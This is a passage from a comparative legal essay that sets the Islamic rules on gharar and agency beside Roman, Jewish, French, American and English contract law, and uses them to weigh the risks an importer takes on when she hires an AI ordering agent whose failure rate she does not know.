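Al-Suwailem hoped to make the question less dependent on opinion. To do so, he puts numbers on the sale of a lost camel. Suppose the camel is worth 1,000 dinars and the owner thinks there is a 20 percent chance of finding it. He will not accept less than 20 percent of 1,000, or 200. If he sells at that price, each side gains or loses the following amounts, compared with not making the sale:

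| Outcome | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Camel found | −800 | +800 |
| Camel not found | +200 | −200 |

The seller loses 800 dinars, even though he has 200 in hand and had already lost the camel. Al-Suwailem's reason is that the seller still owned the camel. If he had kept his claim to it, he would now have the full 1,000.

Whatever happens, one side gains exactly what the other loses. The price is fair on average, because the buyer's 20 percent chance of gaining 800 and his 80 percent chance of losing 200 are each worth 160. But a fair price, even with odds that both sides know, does not make the sale acceptable to al-Suwailem, who objects to one person's gain depending on the other's loss.

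Most contracts are not like this, because they have some outcomes in which both sides gain and others in which only one does. For these al-Suwailem proposes an index, which he calls the "net value of cooperation" and calculates separately for each party. For party A, it is:

*A's expected gain from outcomes where both win − A's expected gain from outcomes where A wins and B loses*

"Expected gain" here means each gain multiplied by its probability, added up over the outcomes in question. A positive index means A stands to gain more from shared success than from B's misfortune. For the lost camel, both parties have an index of −160, since in no outcome do both win.

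The importer's subscription would do much better. Suppose the provider makes a $1,000 profit from her whatever happens. The agent has a 90 percent chance of working well and leaving her $1,800 better off after the fee, and a 10 percent chance of leaving her worse off. Her index is 90 percent of $1,800, or $1,620, because she never gains at the provider's expense. The provider's index is the $900 it expects from cases where she gains minus the $100 it expects from cases where she loses, or $800. Both are positive, so by this measure each side is looking for a beneficial exchange.

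But the calculation never used the size of her loss. Both indexes would be the same whether the agent's failure lost her $500 or $200,000. To account for the difference, Al-Suwailem needs his separate requirement that the risk be negligible. When the seller's profit is fixed, the index also stays positive as long as the buyer comes out ahead more than half the time, so the provider would still pass if the agent had a 49 percent chance of leaving the importer worse off. The index gives some indication of what each party has reason to hope for, but it is a poor guide to whether the importer can bear the risk.

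Al-Suwailem may also be measuring the wrong thing. According to al-Saati, the economist Mahmoud El-Gamal showed that jurists allowed some zero-sum exchanges, in which one side can gain only what the other loses, and that some sales they forbade for gharar have no zero-sum element. El-Gamal (2001), in *An Economic Explication of the Prohibition of Gharar in Classical Islamic Jurisprudence*, treats gharar as trading in risk, which he argues is generally less efficient than sharing it. He adds that the prohibition can be relaxed when a clear economic benefit is available only through a contract with substantial risk. On his account, someone must therefore judge the contract's benefit as well as calculate its gharar.

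A proposal for Islamic digital finance published in 2026 scores each contract from −1 to +1 on specifiability (how clearly the terms state what the parties are agreeing to) and deliverability (how certain it is that the buyer will get it). A contract is valid only if both scores are above zero, so one with 0.95 for specifiability and −0.01 for deliverability fails. The journal accepted the proposal one day after submission, which leaves little time for serious review.

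Still, there is some support for keeping the scores separate. Doing so resembles al-Qarafi's distinction between jahala and gharar, and it fits the majority's view that a good description does not make the sale of a runaway slave valid. Salam is a harder case, because a precise description of ordinary goods makes delivery more certain by letting the seller supply anything that matches it. Better specification can therefore improve deliverability, even if it cannot replace it.

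I doubt that either method can replace the judgment it is meant to constrain. Someone must estimate the probabilities and gains for Al-Suwailem's index, and a panel must decide where a contract falls on each scale of the two-score method. Someone must also choose the cutoff, and the classical definitions differ on how doubtful an outcome has to be to count as gharar. Al-Saati concludes from this difference that the degree of uncertainty cannot by itself separate forbidden gharar from permitted gharar. Even if al-Baji and al-Sarakhsi agreed on the exact chance of blight in an orchard, they could still disagree about whether its dates may be sold.

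Numbers make it easier to see what a disagreement is about. If two people accept the same estimate of the agent's failure rate but still judge the importer's contract differently, more testing will not resolve their disagreement. They need to discuss how large a loss she could absorb, or whether she could get the same help more safely.

### Void contracts and repairable ones

Jurists who agreed that a sale contained too much gharar still disagreed about whether it could be corrected. Bantekas (2024), in *Invalid and Defective Contracts in Islamic Legal Theory*, explains that Hanafis distinguish a void contract (*batil*) from a defective one (*fasid*). A void contract can fail in its basic elements, as when there is nothing lawful to sell. A defective contract has its basic elements but is faulty in some attribute, such as an unclear price. The parties can make it valid by removing the fault.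 Until they do, the buyer has no right to the goods, and the parties may cancel the contract.

Bantekas gives the example of a seller who offers goods at one price for cash and a higher price on credit. The buyer accepts without saying which. The Hanafis consider the sale defective because nobody knows the price, but it becomes valid once the price is known. Shafi'is and Hanbalis generally treat defective and void contracts as the same, so in their view the parties would have to make a new sale. The Malikis have their own detailed classification of irregular contracts.

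Bantekas is not entirely consistent about how gharar affects a contract. He lists it among the causes of a defective contract, but later describes contracts involving gharar as null and void. One way to reconcile the two statements is to treat a contract as defective if the parties could remove the uncertainty themselves, for example by agreeing on a missing price, and as void if they could not, as in the sale of a runaway slave.

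The parties can also deal with uncertainty by letting the buyer reject the goods. According to al-Saati, Malikis allowed the sale of something of an unknown kind if the buyer reserved the right to reject it once he saw it. Hanafi buyers had this right automatically. The schools also disagreed about whether a buyer could pay for one of several items and choose later. Malikis allowed this, Shafi'is and Hanbalis did not, and Hanafis allowed it for up to three items. Some limit makes sense if each additional item leaves the seller less sure what he has sold, though the choice of three looks arbitrary.

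A sale can be void even when both parties are honest, as with the sale of a lost camel. Conversely, al-Suwailem considers a case in which one party hopes to profit from the other's loss, and the other doesn't realize this because he doesn't know the odds. Al-Suwailem calls this deception and holds the first party morally answerable, though a court might still let the contract stand. The importer could be in the other party's position if her provider knew how often its agent failed and she did not.

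Some of her own uncertainty is as easy to fix as the unclear price. If the contract does not state what the provider charges for extra orders, she and the provider can add the figure. An unknown failure rate is harder to fix, but she could ask for a trial period with a right to cancel, or pay part of the fee only after she has seen a few months of orders. She still would not know in advance how the agent will behave, but either arrangement would reduce what she pays if it behaves badly.

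## How specific a mandate must be in the Islamic law of agency

The rules on gharar in sales apply to the service the importer buys. She also authorizes someone to spend her money, which Muslim jurists treated under a different contract, wakala, by which one person appoints another to act for him. They were thinking of human agents, and whether software can be one is a separate question.

In a favorite precedent, the Prophet gave a companion named Urwa a dinar to buy a sheep. Urwa bought two, sold one of them for a dinar, and came back with a sheep and the dinar, and the Prophet blessed his trading. *عقد الوكالة في الفقه الإسلامي مقارناً مع قانون المعاملات المدنية لسنة 1984م* (Al-Amin [الأمين], 2009), a Khartoum thesis that al-Darir supervised, explains that the Hanafis concluded an instruction can leave something out and still be valid, because the Prophet had not described the sheep he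 wanted. By strict analogy with a sale, even this slight ignorance should have voided the appointment. The Hanafis set the analogy aside because the parties to a sale bargain hard against each other, while agency is based on latitude.

The principal must have the power to do the act himself. Shafi'is and Hanbalis add that he must already own what the act concerns, so he cannot appoint someone to sell goods he has yet to buy. The agent must understand the transaction. Itani's *What Are the Conditions for a Valid Agency (Wakala) in Islam?* says this includes knowing that a buyer gets the item and gives up the price, and being able to tell a slightly unfair deal from a very unfair one. Hanafis therefore accept a child as an agent if he understands what he is doing, whereas Shafi'is allow a child only small tasks such as handing out alms. No agent can pray or swear an oath for someone else.

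Al-Amin describes each school's conditions in detail. The principal must know the task, but no school requires the principal to know how good the agent is.

### What the principal has to say

Hanafis apply this requirement mainly to purchases. According to Itani, "Buy land or a house for me" is too vague because it could lead to a dispute, but naming the location and the price is enough. The underlying rule, according to Al-Amin, is that the principal must state either the description or the price if the goods are all of one kind, and both if the word he uses covers several kinds.

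Yet Hanafis accept "buy me whatever you like", which is even vaguer. This is probably because a man who asks for a house has some house in mind, and his agent may buy the wrong one. If he asks for anything at all, he has left the choice to the agent and has no unstated wish that the agent could fail to meet.

Hanbalis generally reject "buy me whatever you like" because the agent may buy more than the principal can pay for. They accept "sell whatever you like of my property", which limits the agent to what the principal owns. The importer could also limit purchases by giving her agent an account with only a month's budget in it.

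Custom fills many of the remaining gaps. Al-Khalaf (2015), in *الأصل في الوكالة الخصوص، وفي المضاربة العموم*, a study of how widely agents may act, gives examples. An agent told to buy a dirham's worth of meat should buy the meat people usually buy in the market, not tripe or a head. An agent told in summer to buy ice should not buy it in winter. Custom would also have narrowed Mona's instructions at the Stockholm café, because an instruction to run a café does not cover buying canned tomatoes for sandwiches if cafés there do not use them that way. But the agent has to know the custom, and a principal may not think to state something that every previous employee already knew.

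When a principal told an agent to sell something but named no price, the schools disagreed about how far custom limited the agent. Most held that he must sell for cash at roughly the market price. Abu Hanifa let him sell at any price, for cash or on credit, because the principal had set no limit. Abu Hanifa's two leading students agreed with the majority, perhaps because a principal who names no price rarely means that any price will do.

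If the principal sets a limit, the agent may usually improve on it. Al-Khalaf gives the example of an agent told to sell for 100 riyals. A sale at 105 binds the principal, but a sale at 80 does not. A sale for gold coins when the principal asked for silver does not bind him either, even if the gold is worth more. An agent who oversteps his instructions must also compensate for any harm he causes. Under these rules, a human clerk who ordered the same mugs three times might have to bear the cost himself, but the importer has no clerk to recover the money from.

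Al-Muhaymid (2015), in *الوكالة وأدلة مشروعيتها وأركانها وشروطها ومبطلاتها*, a guide to agency by a Saudi judicial official, says that an agent may pass the work on to someone else if the principal allows it and may not if the principal forbids it. If the principal is silent, the agent may appoint someone else for work that is beneath him, beyond his ability or too much for one person. For ordinary work he could do himself, Hanbalis have two opinions, and al-Muhaymid prefers the one that forbids it, because the principal trusted this agent and not whomever the agent might choose. In Saudi practice, the agency document now states whether the agent may appoint someone else.

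### "My agent in everything"

Suppose a principal says, "I appoint you in everything, small and great." Shafi'is and Hanbalis hold that this appointment is void because of gharar. Al-Amin reports that the Shafi'is consider the gharar too great because the words cover acts the principal would never permit, such as divorcing his wives or giving his property to charity.

For the Hanbalis he follows Ibn Qudama, who finds "great gharar and great danger" in such a mandate. The agent could give away the principal's property and divorce his wives. He could also marry the principal to many women, leaving him to owe their dowries and the price of whatever the agent bought, "so the harm becomes great".

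Al-Khalaf's summary of the same passage has "great harm" where al-Amin has "great *gharar*". The Arabic words, *darar* and *gharar*, differ by a single letter. Al-Amin's version is more likely to be right because it keeps both words, with *gharar* at the start of the argument and harm at the end. Al-Khalaf himself says elsewhere that an appointment can be valid despite slight ignorance, as long as the ignorance does not lead to *gharar*.

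Ibn Qudama objects to the mandate because nobody can say what it covers, and some of what it might cover would ruin the principal. Putting a large sum at risk does not by itself void a mandate. Shafi'is and Hanbalis both let a man tell his agent to sell everything he owns or collect every debt he is owed. Ibn Qudama allows the debt collection because the principal may know what the debts are. Shafi'is reject an instruction to sell "some of my property", which puts less at risk but does not specify which property.

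Hanafis and Malikis allow the general mandate, though for Hanafis the wording matters a great deal. Al-Amin sets out three versions:

- "You are my agent in everything" authorizes the agent only to look after the principal's property, which is the least an agent can do.
- "You are my agent in everything, and what you do is authorized" lets him carry out any transaction except gifts and divorce, on the opinion that Hanafi jurists follow in practice.
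- "I appoint you in all my affairs that allow an agent" covers the principal's trade if he has a known one, and is void if he does not.

Malikis read the general mandate in light of custom and the principal's interest. Al-Khalaf lists four acts the mandate does not cover: divorcing the principal's wife, marrying off his virgin daughter, selling the house he lives in, and selling the slave who manages his affairs. Al-Amin adds that the agent may not make gifts either, unless the principal has expressly allowed acts that do not benefit him.

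These exceptions are similar to Ibn Qudama's list of dangers. Apart from a minority Hanafi opinion, all four schools therefore agree that a man who gives an agent authority over "everything" has not authorized the agent to divorce the man's wife. They disagree about whether the rest of the mandate is valid once a jurist has removed the dangerous powers.

Al-Khalaf and Al-Amin both think a general mandate is valid. Al-Khalaf prefers the Maliki view because it spares the principal trouble and protects his rights. Al-Amin argues that a man who trusts his agent's honesty and experience should not have to make a new appointment for each new matter. He would still exclude gifts, and Sudan's civil code of 1984 requires the principal to authorize them expressly. Sirour and Abdalla, in *The Rules of Wakala Contract (agency) in Sharia law*, give the director of a company as an example of a general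 agent. They also quote the Sudanese code's definition of agency, which covers only a "known and permissible disposition". Read strictly, that definition would rule out the general mandate that the code later allows.

Excluding dangerous acts works well if the principal or the law can list them. The Maliki exceptions cover the most valuable things in a medieval household, and everyone knew what those were. Such a list is harder to write for an agent that may fail in ways nobody has thought of. The Shafi'i and Hanbali approach has an advantage here, because an agent with a list of permitted acts has no authority to do something that neither party imagined. However, the agent must also ask before dealing with a harmless surprise, such as a supplier who has changed banks.

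### Trading with someone else's money

Hanafi jurists held as a maxim that agency is presumed specific, while a mudaraba, in which a trader works with an investor's money for a share of the profit, is presumed general.

The maxim settles disputes about what an agent was allowed to do. If an ordinary agent says he had permission for a transaction and the principal denies it, the principal's word prevails. But in a mudaraba, the presumption favors whoever claims the wider permission. Al-Khalaf quotes al-Sarakhsi on a trader who sold goods on credit. The investor says he allowed only cash sales, and the trader says he was free to sell for cash or on credit. The trader wins if he swears an oath, unless the investor can prove the restriction.

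The difference comes from what the principal wants. Someone who appoints an agent to buy a house wants one that suits him, and the agent cannot find it without instructions. An investor in a mudaraba wants a profit, and neither side knows in advance which goods will bring one. If the trader had to ask before every purchase, he would miss most of his opportunities. A mandate can even be too narrow. Hanafis, Malikis and Shafi'is hold that a mudaraba is invalid if it confines the trader to goods that are rarely available.

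The trader also has a stake in the result, since he earns nothing unless there is a profit, whereas a paid agent earns his fee either way. This gives the investor some reason to trust the trader's judgment, but the trader answers for lost capital only if he was at fault. He shares in the gains from a bold purchase, while the investor bears the monetary loss if it fails.

That may be why other jurists were more cautious. All the schools accept the presumption about agency, but according to al-Khalaf only Hanafis and Hanbalis accept the one about mudaraba. He infers the Maliki and Shafi'i position from their rulings, which treat the trader much like any other agent. Al-Shirazi, for instance, wrote that the trader may act only with care and caution, and so may not sell below the market price or on credit.

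In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Both let the trader buy and sell without consulting the investor, as long as he follows the custom of merchants. Even Hanafis require express permission before he borrows against the business, lends its money or gives any of it away, but he can bring in a partner if the investor has only told him to use his own judgment.

The importer's provider takes a fixed fee and has no share in her profits, so the agent's authority would start out narrow under this maxim. If she wants it to use some discretion, for example to switch suppliers when one runs out of mugs, she would have to say so.

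### Paying only for the result

In ju'ala the principal specifies the result and leaves the method open. For example, the owner of a lost camel promises a man a wage for bringing it back. The searcher may look wherever he likes, and if he does not find the camel, he gets nothing.

Al-Suwailem works through an example with the same 1,000-dinar camel he used for the gharar sale. Suppose a search raises the chance of finding it by 20 percentage points, so the owner values the search at 200 dinars. Searching costs the other man 180 in time and effort, and they agree on a wage of 200. Compared with making no agreement, each side gains or loses the following amounts:

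| Outcome | Owner | Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Camel found | 0 | +20 |
| Camel not found | 0 | −180 |

If the searcher finds the camel, the owner pays 200 for a search he values at 200, and the searcher earns 20 after his costs. Al-Suwailem counts breaking even as winning, so he says both sides win. A wage of 190 would show this more clearly, because each side would gain 10. The sale of the lost camel had no outcome in which both sides won.

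The wage of 200 is too low for most searches, though. The searcher spends 180 whether or not he succeeds but is paid only if he does, so he needs a 90 percent chance of success to break even. With a 50 percent chance, he would need a wage of 360. The owner might still accept this, because he would pay it only half the time, or 180 on average. The higher wage compensates the searcher for bearing the risk of a wasted search.

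Malikis, Shafi'is and Hanbalis accept ju'ala, a reward promised for a result such as finding lost property, while Hanafis reject it as gharar (excessive uncertainty). According to Al-Suwailem, the majority considered a successful search, which benefits both sides, while the Hanafis considered a failed one, in which the searcher loses his labor and the owner may even have got some use out of it for free.

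The Malikis shared this worry, so they held that ju'ala is valid only if the principal gets no benefit from incomplete work. An owner gains nothing from a failed search for his camel, but a man who hires someone to dig until they strike water may get a useful hole without paying for it if the digger stops early. The Shafi'is did not impose this condition and allowed ju'ala for wells.

The importer would have the same problem if she agreed to pay her provider only for months in which the agent made no mistakes. In a month with 32 good orders and one bad one, she would get nearly all the benefit for nothing. Paying for each correct order would be fairer. But neither arrangement would fully protect her. A failed search costs the owner of the camel nothing, whereas a bad order would leave the importer with a supplier's bill for 2,000 unwanted mugs, which the withheld fee for that order would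 not cover.

### Putting things right afterwards

Islamic law also has several ways to deal with ignorance that remains after the parties agree. They differ in what the buyer or principal can find out and in who bears any loss before he does.

Hanafi law lets a buyer reject unseen goods on inspection, and the seller bears the loss if the goods perish before delivery. Inspection works better for mugs than for an AI agent, because the importer would learn very little by looking at the agent on the day it arrives.

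A buyer who needs longer to find out whether the goods suit him can stipulate a trial period in which he may cancel for any reason. Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i allowed at most three days, while other jurists allowed longer. Under the Hanafi rule, if the goods perish in the buyer's hands during the trial, he owes the price. A trial also reveals only the faults that appear during it. If an agent loses track of old orders, as Mona did, a short trial may end before enough orders have built up for the fault to show.

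Hanbalis allow a buyer to pay for the right to change his mind. He puts down a deposit, which counts toward the price if he goes ahead and stays with the seller if he does not. Al-Suwailem reports that the other schools reject this because the seller would be keeping money without giving anything in return. The buyer at least knows the most he can lose by withdrawing.

A buyer who finds a hidden defect after the sale can return the goods, which puts the loss back on the seller. The schools differ on who holds this right when an agent made the purchase. Al-Amin explains that under Hanafi law, an agent who bought in his own name pays the seller and returns defective goods himself. Shafi'is and Hanbalis see him as a messenger and give these rights to the principal. In either case, the remedy covers defective goods, such as cracked mugs, but not sound goods that nobody needed.

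All the schools treat the agent as a trustee of the principal's property, so the principal bears the loss if the property is lost without the agent's wrongdoing or negligence. Al-Muhaymid says this holds even for a paid agent, because agency is a form of help and making the agent liable for losses that aren't his fault would defeat its purpose. Negligence includes failing to take ordinary precautions. For example, an agent who repays a debt without witnesses is liable if the creditor later denies receiving the money.

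The principal's main protection against a bad agent is the power to dismiss him. Al-Muhaymid writes that either party may end the agency at any time, by words or conduct, and that it also ends if either dies or loses his sanity. A principal therefore does not have to know at the outset how well the agent will perform, as long as he can monitor the agent and dismiss him. But dismissal does not undo what the agent has already done within his authority, so the degree of protection depends on how soon the principal notices a problem. If the importer checks her agent's work once a month, the agent will place about 33 orders between checks.

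## Chance, mistake and silence in Roman, Jewish, civil and common contract law

A Roman could buy a fisherman's next haul before the net went into the water, and he owed the price even if the net came up empty. *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932) contains the rule in a translation of the jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. The jurist Pomponius explains that the buyer has purchased an expectation, and he says the same of birds not yet caught and coins someone is about to throw to a crowd. Later lawyers called this kind of purchase *emptio spei*, the sale of a hope.

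Muslim jurists banned a nearly identical bargain, the sale of a diver's next catch. One report attributes the ban to the Prophet, though *Business Transactions*, a chapter of a later collection, notes that the report's chain of narrators is weak. But a man could hire the diver for an hour and keep whatever the diver found. AIMS-UK's *Prohibition of Gharar in Islam* (2012), a training handout, explains that someone who buys the catch does not know what he is paying for, whereas an hour of a diver's labor is well defined. Hire is not generally exempt, and a Maliki manual on the website of IIUM, a Malaysian university, applies the same ban on uncertain terms to both hire and sale.

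Suppose a dive takes an hour, and one dive in four brings up pearls worth 200 dinars while the others bring up nothing. A catch is then worth 50 dinars on average. A man who pays 50 dinars gets no pearls three times in four, whether he buys the next catch or an hour of diving. The rule therefore does little to protect him from a bad bet, but it does ensure that each side gives something definite, since a hired diver earns his wage by diving, whatever he finds.

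The Roman rule protects the bargain the two men made, and it also stops the fisherman from cheating the buyer of his chance. The buyer accepts the risk that the net will come up empty, but not the risk that the fisherman will refuse to cast it. Celsus, another jurist in the Digest, wrote that a fisherman who refuses to cast the net owes the estimated value of the cast, and that one who casts it and keeps the fish owes the value of the fish.

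A Roman could buy a future thing without buying a chance. Pomponius considered a sale of next season's crops complete only once the crops existed, so the buyer owed nothing if the field was barren. The parties had to settle which kind of sale they meant, and even the sale of a chance could lead to dispute. Wyrwińska's *Kazus złotego trójnoga a przedmiot sprzedaży w kontrakcie 'emptio spei'* discusses a Greek story in which visitors from Miletus bought a catch before anyone could see it, and the net brought up a golden tripod. In Plutarch's version, the buyers and the fishermen quarreled over the tripod until an oracle awarded it to the wisest man alive.

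A buyer who agrees to take any number of fish, including none, has not obviously paid for a tripod. The importer could make a similar argument if her agent did something of a kind that nobody had considered, because she knowingly accepted the risk of bad orders but less clearly accepted that one.

Maimonides (d. 1204), who wrote one of the most influential codes of Jewish law, also discussed the fisherman. He held that nobody can sell what his net will bring up, because he does not own it yet, but a poor fisherman with nothing to eat may sell the day's catch. The Talmud, in Sefaria's *Bava Metzia 16b*, explains such exceptions by the seller's immediate need for a livelihood. On the same page, Rabbi Meir takes the minority view that a person can transfer something that does not exist yet.

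### Accepting a risk knowingly

The French Civil Code classes contracts like the sale of a hope as aleatory. *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*, by Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker, translates the version that France adopted in 2016 and revised in 2018. Under article 1108, a contract is aleatory if the parties agree that its gains and losses will depend on an uncertain event, and commutative if each side's benefit counts as the equivalent of the other's. (In the debate over gharar, "commutative" has a broader sense and covers any exchange as opposed to a gift.) Insurance is aleatory, and so is a life annuity, such as when the buyer of a house pays the seller a monthly sum until the seller dies.

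French couples can buy a home on terms much like those Malik rejected as a wager, with the survivor taking the whole house. But the contract must involve a real chance. Under an older part of the code, an annuity has no effect if the person whose life it depends on was already dead when the parties signed, or dies within twenty days of signing from an illness he already had.

In French law, a party who accepts a risk about some quality of what he is getting cannot later plead mistake about that quality (article 1133). The best-known example is the sale of the painting *Le Verrou*, which its owner sold in 1933 as "attributed to" Fragonard. Experts later decided that it was by Fragonard, and the seller's heirs tried to undo the sale. France's highest civil court rejected their claim in 1987 because both sides had accepted the doubt about who painted it.

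The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981), an influential summary of American contract law, sets out when a mistake lets a party cancel a contract. If both parties were wrong about a basic assumption, and the error materially affects the exchange, the party it hurts can usually cancel (section 152). If only one party was wrong, he must also show that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it (section 153). Neither rule helps a party who bears the risk of the mistake. Under section 154, he bears it if the contract assigns it to him, if a court finds it reasonable to assign it to him, or if he knew that his knowledge was limited and treated it as sufficient, which American lawyers call conscious ignorance.

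Two cases illustrate the difference. In *Sherwood v. Walker* (1887), a Michigan breeder agreed to sell a cow for about $80 because both sides believed she was barren. She turned out to be pregnant and worth at least $750, and the court let the breeder keep her. In *Wood v. Boynton* (1885), a woman in Wisconsin sold a jeweler a small stone for a dollar when neither knew what it was. It was an uncut diamond worth about $700, and the court let the sale stand. Unlike the breeder, who thought he knew what he was selling, the woman knew that she didn't, and this was a reason to hold her to the price. Al-Qarafi, by contrast, counted a buyer's ignorance about such a stone against the sale.

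On this approach, the importer probably bears the risk of an unknown failure rate, because she switches the agent on knowing that fifty good trial orders prove little.

Jewish law holds people to their gambles less readily. Maimonides let a buyer purchase a heap of wheat of unknown weight, but not "whatever this sack contains", which could be straw or gold. He compared that to playing dice, and thought the buyer could not have firmly committed to it.

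He used similar reasoning for an *asmakhta*, a promise to pay or hand something over if a certain event happens. *Mechirah Chapter 11*, from his code, gives the example of a buyer who leaves a deposit and says the seller may keep it if he withdraws. The seller promises to pay back double if he himself withdraws. A buyer who withdraws loses his deposit because the seller already holds it, but a seller who withdraws does not owe double because he never firmly resolved to pay it. The usual explanation is that someone who makes such a promise expects the event not to happen, so he does not take the penalty seriously.

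The parties can make an asmakhta binding by showing that they mean it. They can word the transfer so that it takes effect "from now" if the condition is later met, or make the commitment before a prominent court. Spanish rabbis had a more elaborate method, in which the promisor first formally accepts an unconditional debt of, say, 100 dinars. The creditor then forgives the debt on condition that the promisor keeps his promise. If he doesn't, the creditor can sue for the 100 dinars.

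The result is the same as if the promisor had said "I will pay you 100 if I fail", so the method does not reduce his risk. It only makes him say outright that he owes the money before he hears how he can avoid paying it. A customer who accepts liability for "all charges the agent incurs", assuming none will be unexpected, has made a promise much like an asmakhta. Maimonides would also have objected, because he held that an obligation with no fixed amount, such as feeding someone for five years, does not bind even with full formalities. Most later authorities disagreed.

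### Mistaken purchases and general waivers

Roman jurists released a buyer from a sale if his mistake was sufficiently basic. In Scott's translation, the sale is void if the parties had different fields in mind, or if the seller delivers copper for gold. A buyer may rely on his ignorance unless he has been extremely careless.

The Jewish doctrine of *mekach ta'ut*, or mistaken purchase, is more generous to buyers. A buyer who finds a defect he did not know about may return the goods even years later, as long as he stops using them once he finds it. The seller cannot prevent the return by paying for the loss in value, because the buyer may insist on a perfect article. Local custom decides what counts as a defect. Maimonides did not let a buyer return a slave merely for being a thief or a habitual runaway, reasoning that buyers should expect this of any slave. A provider might similarly argue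 that everyone expects an AI agent to make some mistakes, though that argument would not cover mistakes of an unexpected kind or number.

Maimonides also gave little weight to general waivers. If a seller says "on condition that you do not return it for any defect", the buyer can still return it, because a person who waives money must know how much he is waiving. To give up the right of return, the buyer must accept the particular defect, or any defect that lowers the value by up to a stated amount.

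A long list of defects may not protect the seller either. Suppose a seller says that his cow is blind and lame, that it bites and that it lies down without warning. The buyer can see that it is neither blind nor lame, so he takes the whole list for mere talk. If the cow turns out to bite, he can return it despite the warning. But if the cow really is lame, he had reason to take the warnings seriously, and the sale stands. By this test, a provider that warns of every imaginable failure, including many that customers can see are not real, has not warned them of the real ones.

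American courts are more willing to enforce a general waiver. In *Lenawee County Board of Health v. Messerly* (1982), a couple bought a small apartment building and soon found sewage seeping out of the ground. Neither they nor the sellers had known about the faulty septic system, which made the building unfit to rent. The contract said the buyers accepted the property in its present condition, and the Michigan Supreme Court held that this put the risk on them. Under Maimonides's rule, they could have returned the building because they had never accepted that defect or specified the amount of the loss.

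### When a party must speak

Nobody in the Michigan case was hiding anything. The rule is different when one party knows of the defect and keeps quiet. In Roman law, a seller of land who concealed another person's right over it, such as a right of way, was liable to a buyer who did not know about it. Exilian's *The Roman Law* reproduces the qualification that a seller need not tell a buyer who already knows, because nothing is being concealed from him.

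French law has turned this into a general duty. Under article 1112-1, a party who knows something of decisive importance to the other's consent must disclose it if the other party legitimately does not know it or relies on him to disclose it. The information must have a direct and necessary connection with the content of the contract or with who the parties are. Nobody has to disclose his opinion of what the goods are worth. The party who complains must prove that the other owed him the information, and the other must then prove that he gave it. A breach can lead to damages and sometimes to annulment, and deliberate concealment of a decisive fact is fraud (article 1137). Article 1112-1 also provides that "the parties may neither limit nor exclude this duty" (translation by Cartwright and colleagues).

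A French importer could therefore accept the risk that her agent performs badly, but she could not waive her provider's duty to tell her about failures it knows are decisive for her. As worded, though, article 1112-1 covers only what the provider knows, so a provider that never tests whether its agent forgets old orders has nothing to tell her about that failure.

American law starts from the opposite presumption. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant bought tobacco just after learning that the war with Britain had ended, which was about to send the price up. The Supreme Court said that he did not have to tell the seller. Section 161 of the Restatement lists the only situations in which silence about a known fact counts as a false statement:

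- Speaking would keep an earlier statement from being misleading.
- Speaking would correct the other party's mistake about a basic assumption, and good faith and fair dealing call for it.
- Speaking would correct the other party's mistake about what a document says or does.
- The two are in a relationship of trust that entitles the other party to know.

If the provider has told the importer that its agent never loses track of an order and then learns otherwise, it must correct that statement before she signs. The basic-assumption rule is harder for her to use because it requires a mistake, and the provider could say that she was not mistaken about the failure rate, since she knew she did not know it. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" would strengthen this argument by making it easier to call her ignorance conscious, even though it would give her almost no information about the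 agent. A court could then hold her to the risk she took and excuse the provider's silence for the same reason.

English insurance law developed a much stronger duty to disclose. In *Carter v Boehm* (1766), George Carter, the governor of a British fort in Sumatra, had insured it against capture by a European enemy. The French took it, and the underwriter refused to pay because Carter had not told him how weak the fort was. Lord Mansfield, the judge, reasoned that an underwriter calculates a chance from facts that usually only the insured person knows, so good faith forbids either side to exploit the other's ignorance by withholding such facts. Carter still won, because the underwriter in London could judge the danger of a French attack for himself and had not asked about the state of the fort.

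Later law made the duty harsher, and under an act of 1906 an insurer could cancel a whole policy because of a single material omission, even an innocent one. The Insurance Act 2015 now requires a business to make a "fair presentation" of the risk. It must disclose, in a reasonably clear and accessible way, the material facts it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer what further questions to ask. If a business carelessly leaves out a fact that would have raised its premium from £800 to £1,000, the insurer pays 80 percent of the claim. Since 2013, consumers have not had to volunteer information, only to take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts.

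The seller of an AI agent usually knows more about it than the buyer, whereas in insurance the buyer usually knows more. That difference should not matter much, since Mansfield imposed the duty on both sides. His example was an underwriter who takes a premium to insure a voyage when he privately knows that the ship has already arrived. The words "ought to know" would help the importer, because they would stop a provider from escaping the duty by not looking.

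Set side by side, the rules are as follows:

| Body of law | May a competent party knowingly accept a very large uncertainty? | Must the better-informed party speak? |
|---|---|---|
| Most jurists of gharar | Not in an exchange, apart from cases of need | Yes, about hidden defects |
| Roman law | Yes, if he is buying the chance itself | Yes, about burdens on land that the buyer does not know of |
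| Maimonides | Only within limits, and some promises need a special form | In effect yes, since the buyer can return goods for a defect he has not accepted |
| French law | Yes | Yes, about decisive facts, and the parties cannot exclude the duty |
| American law | Yes | Only in the situations listed in section 161 |
| English insurance law | Yes, if the insured has a stake in what is insured | Yes for businesses, while consumers must take care in what they tell the insurer |

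The condition in the last row dates from 1774. Before then, people in London could take out policies on the lives of strangers, which were bets on when those strangers would die. Parliament made such policies void, even when both sides understood the odds, unless the buyer had an interest in the insured person's life. The rule is close to Malik's objection to the two men who wagered on which would outlive the other, although Parliament left ordinary life insurance alone.

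### May the parties waive the limit?

The best argument for letting people gamble is that they often have good reasons to. The fisherman needs money before he sails, and a merchant who buys many hauls can absorb the loss from a few empty nets. Forbidding the sale leaves both worse off, which the rabbis seem to have recognized when they made an exception for the hungry fisherman. Somebody also has to try a new product first, since nobody can learn how an ordering agent performs over a year in a small firm until one has used it that long. And the importer knows better than a judge what a bad month would cost her and how much she values the evenings the agent would free up.

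Such bans are also easy to get around. A merchant who may not buy the diver's catch can hire the diver, and a promisor with a learned rabbi's help can turn an asmakhta into a debt. The people left with void contracts will tend to be those without expert help.

But a person's ignorance can undermine her waiver as well as her contract. If the importer has no idea how much the agent might cost her, she also has no idea what she gives up by waiving her right to complain. Maimonides's rule about waivers rests on this idea. The provider also usually writes the contract. If one sentence could cancel the duty to speak, most providers would include it, and a provider that listed its agent's failures would look worse than competitors that listed none. Reading more carefully would not help the importer, because none of the contracts would contain the information.

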